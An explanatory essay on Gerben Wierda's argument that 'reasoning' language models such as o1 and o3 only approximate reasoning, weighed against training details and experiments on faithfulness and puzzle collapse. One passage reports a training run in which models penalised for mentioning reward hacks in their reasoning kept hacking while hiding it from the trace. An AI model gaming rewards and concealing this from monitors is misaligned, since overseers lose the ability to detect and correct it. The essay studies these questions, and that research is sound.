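# Gerben Wierda's critique of "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3

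## Who Gerben Wierda is and how OpenAI's reasoning models work

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which people then use to generate text. In September 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released o1, a large language model that writes out lengthy intermediate working before it answers. OpenAI called o1 a reasoning model, its successor o3 got the same label, and the rest of the industry adopted the term. Gerben Wierda, an IT architect in the Netherlands who writes about these systems on his own site, thinks the term is wrong. He thinks the models only add a layer to the approximation that earlier language models already did, and that they produce text resembling the result of reasoning without actually reasoning.

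### Wierda's work and his view of intelligence

Wierda's background is in the computer systems of large organisations. According to Iasa Global's *Gerben Wierda*, a profile from an association of IT architects, he has been lead architect at APG, which manages about 500 billion euros for some five million members of Dutch pension funds. Before that he was lead architect of the Dutch judiciary and ran the forensic IT department of the Dutch Forensic Institute. He also wrote two books known in his field. *Mastering ArchiMate* teaches a standard notation for drawing how an organisation's processes, software and hardware fit together. *Chess and the Art of Enterprise Architecture* criticises the hidden assumptions in the usual ways of governing them.

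Wierda criticizes AI without idealizing human intelligence. On the front page of his site, he describes human intelligence as mostly "mental automation", which makes people fast and energy-efficient but also "quick and dirty", and which is hard to change, as all automation is. He hopes that "we're intelligent enough to accept that we're not very intelligent". In an older article, however, he proposes imagination as the key to real intelligence and suggests that self-driving cars may need it because reacting to sensors will not be enough.

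His expectations of digital technology are equally sober. He expects a "Complexity Crunch" rather than the singularity some forecasters predict, a point past which machine intelligence improves itself at a runaway pace. In *Can We Break Through the Inertia that Plagues IT-Change?* (2025), he argues that digital logic is brittle and that organisations keep adding more of it in interdependent form, so every further change gets harder. His example is a shared administrative system that began on paper in 1999 and that its owner publicly called a failure in 2014, at a cost he recalls as 100 million euros. Its builders had joined a database to a file system. When something went wrong, the database rolled back to its earlier state but the file system did not, and getting the two back in sync could take eight hours of manual work.

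Wierda's writing on language models appears under the heading "ChatGPT and Friends". In October 2023 he gave a conference talk on what these programs do. Introducing the recording, Wierda (2023) called the transformer architecture, the network design inside them, "completely irrelevant for most of us" and promised an account that was non-technical but correct. Readers need little more than such an account to follow the dispute over reasoning models, because most of it concerns the procedure a model uses to produce text.

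### One token at a time

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses its parameters and its context to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The parameters are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. The context is all the text the model has in front of it. The software around the model then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. It adds that token to the end of the context, and the calculation repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the answer.

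In symbols, if *c* is the user's prompt and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the tokens of the answer, then

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *c*) = P(*x*₁ | *c*) × P(*x*₂ | *c*, *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

The same parameters supply every factor on the right. Only the text behind the bar grows.

*What exactly are “reasoning” and “thinking” models?*, an explainer from 2025, points out that a model that writes more before answering is in effect making its prompt longer, because its own words enter the calculation in the same way as the user's. This helps when each step is easier to predict than the whole answer, as with 17 × 24. To answer at once, the model must give the right digits the highest probability straight from the question. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68, both results are in the context and it only has to add them.

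Researchers call such written-out intermediate steps a chain of thought. At first, users got models to produce them by asking. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces the "think step by step" trick to a May 2022 paper, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. The trick sharply improved accuracy on mathematical and symbolic tasks, which surprised researchers because nobody had trained the models to work that way. The 2025 explainer reports that it also produced a 14% gain on *Jeopardy* quiz questions for Meta's Llama 3.2 model.

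### What the training of o1 added

Willison described o1 as a specialised extension of this trick. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to write the steps without users having to ask for them. In this kind of training, a person or a program scores the model's outputs, and the training process adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to recognise and correct its mistakes, to break hard steps into simpler ones, and to try another approach when the current one fails.

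Exactly how OpenAI scored the chains is less clear than many accounts suggest. The 2025 explainer credits o1's success to a method that scores every intermediate step, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention such a method. The system card for o3, the safety document published with that model, describes only "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought". *o1 a technical primer*, an analysis on the Alignment Forum, finds no explicit search algorithm in o1, meaning a separate program that lays out possible moves and compares them, but notes that OpenAI has kept quiet about the details.

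The best public view of such training comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months after o1 and published the method. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek scored only the final output. On a mathematics problem, a program compared the model's result with the known one. On a programming problem, it ran the code against prepared tests. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) add that the model produced 16 outputs for each question, and they name the algorithm, GRPO, which grades each output against the others in its group:

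advantage of output *i* = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs reach the right answer and receive a reward of 1, while the other 12 receive 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right outputs more probable and those in the wrong outputs less probable. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, their rewards are identical, so the question contributes nothing to training.

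This scheme does not grade the steps, so a chain that contains an error but reaches the right number gets the same reward as a correct derivation. Even so, R1-Zero's accuracy and response length rose together during training, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of good reasoning to copy. Its responses grew longer because longer working led to more reward.

The scheme also needs answers that a program can check, so it improves performance more on some kinds of task than on others. OpenAI had people compare anonymous answers from o1-preview, the early version of o1, and GPT-4o, its standard model at the time. The raters preferred o1-preview by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not in some tasks that were mainly about language.

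This kind of training changes the model's parameters but doesn't change the loop that generates text. In use, o1 still computes probabilities, adds a token and starts again. IBM, which has a commercial interest in promoting the technology, acknowledges in *What is a reasoning model?* that reasoning models still make predictions, such as what word should come next, and that their "thought process" is more a convenient phrase than a literal one. Wierda says these models add another "level of indirection" when approximating, which fits IBM's description. This doesn't settle whether a long and well-trained run of predictions can amount to reasoning.

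### More computation for each answer

Each token requires another round of calculation, so a longer chain of thought uses more inference-time compute, the computation a model does while answering. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy kept rising with more training and with more inference-time compute. Its charts put compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further step up in accuracy required multiplying the compute.

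A long chain is one way to spend the extra computation. Another is to run the whole loop many times on the same question and choose among the results. OpenAI did both on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States:

| System and method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% |
| o1, one attempt | 74% |
| o1, most common answer among 64 attempts | 83% |
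| o1, best of 1,000 attempts as ranked by a learned scoring function | 93% |

Most of the improvement came from a single chain, before any voting. The last two rows describe more than a model writing one text, because a procedure outside the loop chooses the answer. The gains from voting also level off. According to the Stanford slides, voting raised the score of Minerva, an earlier Google model, on a mathematics benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the score stopped rising before 100 samples.

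OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users and showed them a model-generated summary instead, but billed the hidden "reasoning tokens" as output. Willison noted that the company advised developers to set aside around 25,000 of these tokens for prompts that benefit from the new models, and that a request could take from a few seconds to several minutes. OpenAI said it wanted to monitor the chain for signs of manipulation, for example, which meant leaving it unpolished, and it did not want to show users unpolished text. It also cited competitive advantage, which Willison took to mean stopping rivals from training on the text. He called the decision a big step backwards for anyone who needs to know how a model handled a prompt.

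### What a reasoning trace looks like

The hidden text is less exotic than the secrecy made it seem. Anyone can inspect a reasoning trace, the chain of thought that a model produces on one occasion, in models with downloadable parameters, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes that model's output format. The model first produces a marker that opens a channel named "analysis", and then ordinary sentences in which it works on the problem. Next it produces a closing marker, a marker that opens a channel named "final", and the answer. All of this is one continuous run of tokens from one model, and a simple program uses the markers to send the two parts to different places.

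Even the setting for how hard the model should "think" is text. For GPT-OSS, it is a short line in the instructions placed before the conversation, such as "Reasoning: low", and the model has been trained to write less when that line is present. One program for running DeepSeek's models sets maximum effort by adding a paragraph that tells the model to be very thorough and to test its logic against edge cases. To turn thinking off, the same program inserts the closing marker itself, so the model continues as if it had already finished thinking.

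OpenAI has not published the raw format of o1 or o3, so it has to be inferred from GPT-OSS. The inference is fairly safe because OpenAI says both models produce a long chain of thought before they respond.

### o3, and the spread of the method

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with a striking result on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks meant to test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples. It released the model publicly on 16 April 2025. In the release post, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had used the same method with ten times as much training compute and ten times as much inference-time reasoning, and that performance was still improving.

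The one real novelty in the released o3 was that OpenAI had trained it to use tools in the middle of its chain of thought, which complicates any account of it as pure text prediction. It could search the web, crop or rotate an image, or write and run a Python program. The results are added to the context, and the model continues from there. With Python available, o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 AIME. When it uses Python for a sum, the model predicts the text of the program, but an interpreter does the arithmetic exactly.

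Both models are now out of date, but their training method is still in use. OpenAI has withdrawn o3 from ChatGPT, and said when it released the model that it was merging the o-series with its general GPT models. *OpenAI replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 family plus o3 and o4-mini*, a news report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls o1 the first commercial model trained by reinforcement learning to generate chains of thought, and says that others followed within months. IEEE Spectrum lists Google's Gemini 2.5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek's R1 alongside o3 as models that use this approach. By April 2026 the writer Robin Sloan (2026), in *Reasoning models don't so much think as navigate*, was describing long, circuitous thinking traces as simply what new language models produce. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, ranks this development alongside the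 invention of language models.

The word "reasoning" has become jargon. In a passage reproduced in *Simulated reasoning* (2025), the journalist Benj Edwards defines it as "devoting more compute time to solving a problem", which does not imply that the model applies logic systematically. Willison disliked the term from the start because he saw no robust definition of it for language models, but he used it anyway. Wierda's objection goes further than either. It also applies well beyond o1 and o3, which OpenAI has already replaced, because the leading developers now build their models this way.

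## Wierda's case that the models approximate reasoning

Wierda called his post on these systems "Generative AI 'reasoning models' don't reason, even if it seems they do". He summarizes it in *Welcome to R&A*, the front page of his site. Anyone who looks inside reasoning models such as "GPT4-o3" (OpenAI's o3), he writes, will find that they "add a certain depth" and at the same time "add nothing at all. Not 'reasoning' anyway." In his view, they add another "level of indirection" when approximating, which is sometimes "powerful" and always "costly".

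Wierda's argument depends on the word "approximating". If older models only produced text that resembled what someone who understood the question would write, then models that produce both the working and the answer in the same way are still approximating.

### A level of indirection

In programming, indirection means storing where to find a value instead of the value itself. For example, a program that needs a customer's address can store the address or look it up elsewhere each time. Looking it up is more flexible, because correcting the address in one place corrects it for every program that looks there. But it takes extra time, and the program ends up with an address either way. An old programmers' saying, usually credited to the computer scientist David Wheeler, is that another level of indirection will solve any problem in computing. Wierda, an IT architect, very likely had this saying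 in mind.

Applied to language models, the natural reading is that an older model goes straight from the question to an approximate answer, while a reasoning model first approximates the form of reasoning steps and then approximates an answer that follows from them. If *c* is the question, *z* a chain of thought the model might write and *a* an answer, the probability of ending up at *a* is

P(*a* | *c*) = Σ P(*z* | *c*) × P(*a* | *c*, *z*), summed over all possible chains *z*

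In practice the model writes one chain and continues from it. The same parameters supply both factors, and both are predictions of text. In this sense the models "add nothing at all". The gain comes from P(*a* | *c*, *z*), the probability of the answer given the prompt and the chain, which can be close to 1 for a good chain even when the model would probably have missed the answer without it.

The earlier multiplication, 17 × 24, which is not Wierda's example, shows how much this can matter. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a model produces 408 only 40% of the time when it answers at once, but gets each of the lines 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408 right 98% of the time. Its chance of getting all three lines right is 0.98³, or about 94%.

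Now suppose the model picks 64 instead of 68. The context then contains 17 × 4 = 64, and the most likely continuation is 340 + 64 = 404, which is added correctly but is the wrong answer. The loop never goes back to change a token, but the model may later write a correction, such as that the last digit must be 8 because 7 × 4 = 28. Long chains depend on such corrections, because even if each line has a 98% chance of being right, the chance of getting 35 lines right in a row is below half.

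A tired person with a pencil who misremembers 17 × 4 can also get 404, and nobody would deny that this person was doing arithmetic. The wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model merely follows the form of arithmetic. The example explains how written steps help and how they fail, but it doesn't settle whether those steps count as reasoning.

Real models behave much like this. The machine-learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux asked ChatGPT how many Ls there are in "LOLLAPALOUZA". It failed, although it could answer for the correct spelling, "LOLLAPALOOZA", which people had often used to expose its limits. When told to spell the word out before counting, it got the misspelled version right too. Varoquaux also found that most chatbots were so bad at tic-tac-toe that they declared victory after losing, but they became unbeatable when he switched on the "reasoning" option. The first result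 looks like approximation from familiar material, as Wierda would expect. The tic-tac-toe result shows that this "sometimes powerful" approximation can be very effective.

Wierda's phrase "certain depth" may also be more accurate than he intends. A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* explains that when a calculation needs more successive stages than the remaining layers allow, the model can continue only by writing an intermediate result as a token and feeding it back through the layers from the start. It likens a chain of thought to adding layers as the model goes. Meaningless filler tokens don't have this effect because they carry no result forward. Mathematical work on circuits similarly indicates that, without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth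 faces strong limits on the problems it can solve as its inputs grow longer.

Wierda's "nothing at all" is too strong if it is about computation, because writing out steps lets a network carry out calculations that it could not finish in a single pass. He follows it with a narrower claim, "Not 'reasoning' anyway", which is the one he has to defend.

The extra computation and expense are easier to agree on. The answer 408 takes about one token, while the three lines of working take perhaps thirty. In 2025, *What exactly are “reasoning” and “thinking” models?* concluded that for most questions a reasoning model was slower, more expensive and barely better than an ordinary one.

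### The pensions paper

Wierda made a similar argument before o1 was released, in a May 2024 article titled "When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind". ChatGPT had shortened a 50-page paper on pensions and left out its main proposal, which took up about a quarter of the main text. According to *Worth Reading*, a recommendation on a computer-networking blog, Wierda explains that a useful summary requires understanding the text, which language models don't do, so they can shorten it but may miss the significant parts. The blogger admits having been wrong to think that summaries might be an interesting use for these programs.

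Wierda later saw the same pattern in reasoning models. A model asked to summarize a paper produces text that looks like a summary without understanding the paper, and a reasoning model likewise produces text that looks like reasoning steps without working the problem out. Readers see the familiar form and assume that the usual process produced it.

The pensions paper is thin evidence. It is a single document, and such a large omission could also have a more ordinary cause, such as trouble with long files. The test also used systems from 2024, which newer ones have since replaced. In a later addendum to the post, Wierda reports a summary by Google's Gemini that he found good.

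That was a candid admission, but it creates a problem for his argument. If a good summary requires understanding, Gemini understood the text. But if Gemini summarized the text well without understanding it, ChatGPT's bad summary is no longer evidence that ChatGPT lacked understanding, since a system can lack it and still do well. Wierda can accept the second option, because he never said that approximation always fails. In that case, though, neither success nor failure on a single text is evidence for or against his view.

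His view would be easier to test if it predicted which texts the models fail on. A system that approximates should do well on texts like those it has seen many times and badly on a text whose main point is unusual or sits in an unexpected place. Varoquaux's misspelled festival fits this prediction, but one omitted pension proposal isn't enough to confirm it.

### "Much like a person would"

Wierda puts "reasoning models" in quotation marks, and he objects partly to how companies sell them. In the product announcement for o1-preview, OpenAI (2024) described models that "spend more time thinking through problems before they respond, much like a person would". It added that training had taught them to "refine their thinking process" and "recognize their mistakes". In a technical post the same day, OpenAI wrote that its training teaches the model "how to think productively", and that the model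 needs "freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form". OpenAI uses these terms without quotation marks. The one exception is its statement that the chain of thought allows it to "read the mind" of the model, which it makes on the condition that the chain is faithful and legible.

Other companies went further. *AI at Work*, an article for business customers by Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announces a new reality "in which AI can think and reason like humans". In February 2025, the journalist Sigal Samuel wrote in *Is AI really thinking and reasoning* that the big story of the past six months was AI companies' claim that their models could genuinely reason, the way people do when they want to solve a problem. Her description fits Microsoft's wording better than OpenAI's, which mostly compares how long a person and a model take and what they do with the time.

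Within weeks of the launch, Cybernetic Forests' *A Critique of Pure LLM Reason* also objected to the term "reasoning", calling it a "poetic interpretation" of what happens in o1. For example, it treats OpenAI's line about recognising mistakes as a story about a technical process that weighs good tokens against bad ones. It also sees harm in calling the process "reason", because the word gives automated decisions an air of judgment and responsibility although nobody inside the system can answer for them. Some of the newsletter's technical guesses now look wrong, such as the idea that a separate model writes the steps for GPT-4o to follow, but its point about responsibility does not depend on them.

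Critics and admirers often describe the mechanism in nearly the same way. *What exactly are “reasoning” and “thinking” models?*, which concludes that the models have learned to reason, explains why more text helps by comparing the process to Twenty Questions, in which it is much easier to guess after nineteen questions than after one. Cybernetic Forests, which concludes that the models are still parrots, compares chain-of-thought prompting to turning a fill-in-the-blank quiz into a multiple-choice one. In both accounts, written steps narrow down what can come next.

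IBM takes both positions on one page. It describes reasoning models as trained to produce a sequence of tokens that "resembles a human thought process", which is close to Wierda's view that the models approximate reasoning, and then suggests that this seems to unlock "latent reasoning capabilities".

Wierda charges that such systems bamboozle their users. In the post on summarising, he borrows the writer Baldur Bjarnason's comparison of a chatbot to a psychic's con, in which the client supplies most of the meaning and credits the psychic with it. *A psychic’s con* (2025), a reply to Bjarnason on Freethought Blogs, objects that such dismissals need a definition of intelligence that isn't circular, and that nobody has one: "I don't know. Bjarnason doesn't know." It also argues that language models plainly have a kind of memory, and confidently predicts that GPT, asked to analyse a Panther tank,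 would mention its notoriously bad transmission. That may well be true, but Wierda can accept it, because recalling facts about tanks is not the same as understanding or reasoning about them.

One weakness of the comparison with psychics is that psychics rely on statements too vague to check, whereas anyone with a calculator can check 408. Users who check will know whether the answer is right, but they may still be deceived about how the model reached it, and describing the model as "thinking" encourages that mistake. Users are more likely to be deceived by a summary, because people ask for one when they don't intend to read the original.

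### Whether prediction rules out reasoning

The computer scientist Bertram Højer gives a more formal version of Wierda's kind of argument in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025). He treats a language model as a finite-order Markov kernel, a fixed rule that takes a context of limited length and returns the probabilities of the next token. On this view, output that looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities the model has learned. Højer argues that the definitions of reasoning in key papers of the field don't fit such systems. Jintian Shao and Yiming Cheng reach a similar conclusion in a paper quoted in Hitachi Vantara's *AI Is Magic, Sort Of*. They write that a chain of thought works by constraining a model's output to "sequences that resemble coherent thought processes".

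This description of the loop is correct, but it would remain correct however good the model became. Even a rule that always returned the correct next token of a valid proof would be a Markov kernel. The description specifies the model's inputs and outputs, but not how the network computes the probabilities. A person typing a proof also produces it one character at a time, each depending on the earlier ones, and this doesn't show how the person worked out the proof.

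The fact that a model generates text token by token does not show that it doesn't reason. The argument also needs the premise that nothing produced by predicting text can be reasoning, and whether that is true depends on what reasoning is. The industry uses the word loosely to mean spending more computation on a problem. In that sense, o1 reasons by definition and Wierda is wrong, but he clearly means something more demanding. If reasoning means applying logical rules without fail, the models don't qualify, but neither do most people, and a pocket calculator comes close.

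Wierda's argument works best if reasoning means understanding what the steps mean and taking them because of that meaning. His post on summarising relies on the same idea. This definition is close to what most people mean by the word, and it would explain why high scores don't persuade him. But he then needs a way to detect understanding without relying on results, since he accepts that approximation can produce good ones. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about language models, calls the question of "real" reasoning primarily philosophical because it depends on a clear definition, which the critics rarely give.

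In *With the launch of o3-pro, let's talk about what AI "reasoning" actually does*, Benj Edwards argues that matching patterns and reasoning need not exclude each other, which weakens the contrast further. He also notes that developers can make up for some of the models' weaknesses by connecting them to calculators and formal verification systems. In the multiplication example, a calculator would prevent the slip that led to 404. "Indirection" still describes this well, arguably better, but "approximating" describes only the model's share of the work.

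### The comparison with people

Wierda's low opinion of human thought makes his position harder to defend. If human intelligence is mostly quick and dirty "mental automation", then producing plausible results automatically can't by itself separate models from people. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper recalls automatically that 7 × 4 is 28. People still call the whole calculation reasoning, so a chain of automatic steps can apparently count as reasoning.

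Similar behaviour doesn't prove a similar process. In *The cost of thinking*, an MIT News article, Jennifer Michalowski notes that reasoning models, like people, need time for complex problems. But a slow computer program also needs time for them. She quotes a remark, much more modest than the marketing, that the builders of these models "don't care if they do it like humans" as long as the systems perform well.

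Wierda's qualifier "mostly" leaves room for something in people that isn't automation. His older article suggests that this might be imagination, the ability to picture a situation that is not there and act on it. But when a reasoning model abandons one approach and writes out what would follow from another, the text has the form of imagining, and Wierda would presumably call it another approximation. He needs a task that requires imagination and that approximation can't do. He has suggested driving, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, which suggests either that the cars have some imagination or that driving was the wrong test.

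## The case that the models do reason, and what experiments show

The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert doesn't think the models need to pass any such test. His Interconnects article *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025) uses Ross Taylor's definition of reasoning as "drawing conclusions by generating inferences from observations". Reasoning models break a problem down and keep trying until they reach an answer, so by this definition they reason, if sometimes badly. Lambert compares human reasoning to the flapping of birds' wings, which early inventors copied but aeroplanes turned out not to need.

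The comparison shows that a different mechanism needn't matter. But people disagree about what counts as reasoning, whereas anyone can see whether a machine is in the air. Lambert's definition is also so wide that it covers a spam filter, which draws a conclusion about an email by statistical inference from its words. Wierda could readily accept that o1 reasons in that sense.

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) accept most of Wierda's description: the models imitate a person thinking out loud, lack grounding in experience, don't understand in any demanding sense, and fail easily. But they argue that a reasoning model, unlike a parrot, also uses what it has written. It tests a path, drops it if it fails and tries another, so it gets new information from its own output. They add that people also learn by imitation before they understand, and that many use methods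 they couldn't justify. Kempt and Lavie conclude that some reasoning is a behaviour that doesn't require understanding.

Felin and Holweg argue that a system with only data can't strictly deduce anything because, unlike people, it has no causal expectations about what can and can't happen. Kempt and Lavie reply that most people, most of the time, also go by experience. That seems right, but they define reasoning as solving problems or producing new information through "one's own intellectual capacity", and Wierda disputes that the models have such a capacity. Still, their account is easier to test than Lambert's. If the reasoning consists of writing out steps, testing them and trying again, the written steps should affect the answer.

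### Whether the written steps do the work

People often confuse three claims: that the trace does not faithfully report how the model reached its answer, that the model would have reached the answer without the trace, and that the system does not reason. The third is Wierda's claim, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Someone can see the solution to a problem immediately and then write down a tidy derivation that played no part in finding it, and nobody would conclude that this person can't reason.

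Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step contributes. They cut a chain off after a given step, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability of the answer it had reached with the full chain. Then they slightly changed the numbers in that step and measured again. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, because a step can be redundant in a sound chain and still be able to rescue a damaged one. The score is the average size of the two effects:

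score of a step = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

They call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that changing it moves the probability of the answer by an average of at most half a percentage point. On MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of the decorative steps were self-checks. In one example, the chain contained a correct check of a corrupted calculation, but the model still gave the wrong answer.

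So a trace can look like careful verification when the model isn't verifying anything, which supports the claim that traces are unfaithful. The claim that traces are not needed has less support. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left accuracy largely unchanged, but removing the highest-scoring steps made it collapse quickly. If the trace had no effect on the answer, it wouldn't matter which steps were removed. Retraining a smaller model on 300 of the shortened chains kept its MATH accuracy at 88% and cut the average length by a third, from 732 tokens to 488. The paper reports the cut as 66%, which is roughly the share that remained.

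Even when the extra tokens help, their meaning may not be the reason. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes work from the lab of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University. Replacing a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not lower its performance on a formal reasoning task. In a 2024 experiment at New York University, strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain. Dots carry no intermediate results forward, so long calculations can't work this way in general. Kambhampati compares the traces to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

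Training can also make a trace less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, that penalised reward hacks (ways to score well without doing the task properly) in the model's written reasoning. According to the passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the traces left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause.

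This is strong evidence about faithfulness but has no bearing on the other two claims. It also suggests that unfaithfulness isn't inherent to these systems, since the traces mentioned almost nine in ten hacks before the penalty took effect.

### Puzzles of rising difficulty

The best-known experiment against the models came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, restacking blocks, and ferrying actors and their agents across a river without leaving any actor with another actor's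 agent unless the actor's own agent was also present.

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, its ordinary counterpart. They took 25 samples per model at each level of difficulty and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on hard ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. This was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, didn't help.

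Critics replied within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) noted that some of the river puzzles had no solution and that Apple had scored them as failures. Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Apple's team dropped the unsolvable cases and noted that the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Lawsen also argued that the models reached their token limit. At about ten tokens per move, however, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before that. He suggests that the models stopped early instead, and some outputs do break off with a remark about length. But stopping early would not explain an illegal move, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

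A better objection is that small errors add up. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculate that a model that gets 99.99% of its moves right has only a 44% chance of completing the 8,191 moves for 13 disks. This explains part of the collapse, but probably not all. If half of all attempts go wrong by move 40 and the error rate is constant, that rate is about 1.7% per move, and roughly four in ten attempts at the 31-move puzzle should fail. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move puzzle almost perfectly, so errors seem to become more frequent as the puzzle grows.

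*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows that much depends on whether a model has to work in a single long chain. Its method assigns each move to a separate model call, takes votes until one answer leads by a set margin, and discards responses that show signs of trouble. This solved a task of more than a million steps, the scale of a 20-disk tower, without a mistake. The models could evidently make each move but couldn't keep doing so in one run, and people had to design the division of labour that got around this.

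Access to tools also affects the results. In Khan and colleagues' trials, OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini failed at the river puzzle with five pairs when it could only write text, and it sometimes declared solvable versions impossible. When it could run Python, it solved a version with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first plan failed in its own simulation, so it switched to another that worked. GPT-4o, with the same access to Python, produced an invalid solution and did not detect the error. The difference must therefore come from the models, although one comparison on one puzzle is weak evidence. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning, like a teacher who asks students to solve integrals by hand.

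None of this shows that traces are unfaithful or unneeded. At medium difficulty, the written steps helped. The collapse is relevant to whether the system reasons, but it supports a weaker claim than Wierda's. It suggests that the models of early 2025 couldn't reason reliably over long sequences. As Interconnects puts it, "individual failures cannot be a proof of absence". Many people would also lose track during a sequence of 255 moves. The results are also getting old. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that they came from a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody quoted in the article had rerun the tests.

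### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

One of Apple's results supports Wierda's critique better than the collapse does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only four in the river puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few larger river puzzles in training because they are rare on the web. A system that approximates familiar text should fail this way. Lawsen instead attributes the difference to the puzzles themselves, since each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, while some of the other puzzles require search.

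A cleaner test changes how familiar a problem is and leaves its difficulty alone. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, report results on Blocksworld, a set of 600 block-stacking problems, and on Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same problems with the names of the objects and actions disguised:

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
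| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97% | 42.6% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

A perfect logician would score the same in both columns, while a system that depended entirely on familiar wording would score zero in the second, as the older models did. The reasoning models fit neither description, and the jump from 0% to about half is hard to reconcile with the idea that they "add nothing at all". But changing the names, which makes no logical difference, lowered o1-preview's score by 45 percentage points.

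Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, went further and controlled everything a model had seen. They trained small models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. The first moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The second moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. The models learned to write out the intermediate steps and then the answer. They were right 100% of the time on combinations they had practised. When they had practised every pair except the second operation applied twice, they got that pair right 0.01% of the time. On that pair, their written steps were always correct, but their answers almost never followed from them.

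This experiment comes closer than any other to Wierda's picture. The paper even uses his verb in its hypothesis that models generate chains that "approximate those observed during training". The reverse result is weaker evidence than it appears. Models that had practised the two operations in one order and then had to do them in the other wrote the wrong steps but got every answer right, which the paper treats as a sign of unfaithfulness. But the order doesn't affect the answer, since APPLE becomes CCYRN either way. The models presumably wrote out the steps in the order they had practised, which is also a valid way to derive the answer.

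It's a long way from these models to o1. They knew nothing except a few letter games, and they learned by copying worked examples, not by the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. Adding a tiny share of the new combination to their training, about 0.015%, was enough for them to pick it up quickly. Larger models that the team retrained on the same games, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, did show similar weaknesses. The paper also offers a theorem:

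expected test error ≤ training error + 2*B* × *D* + a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows

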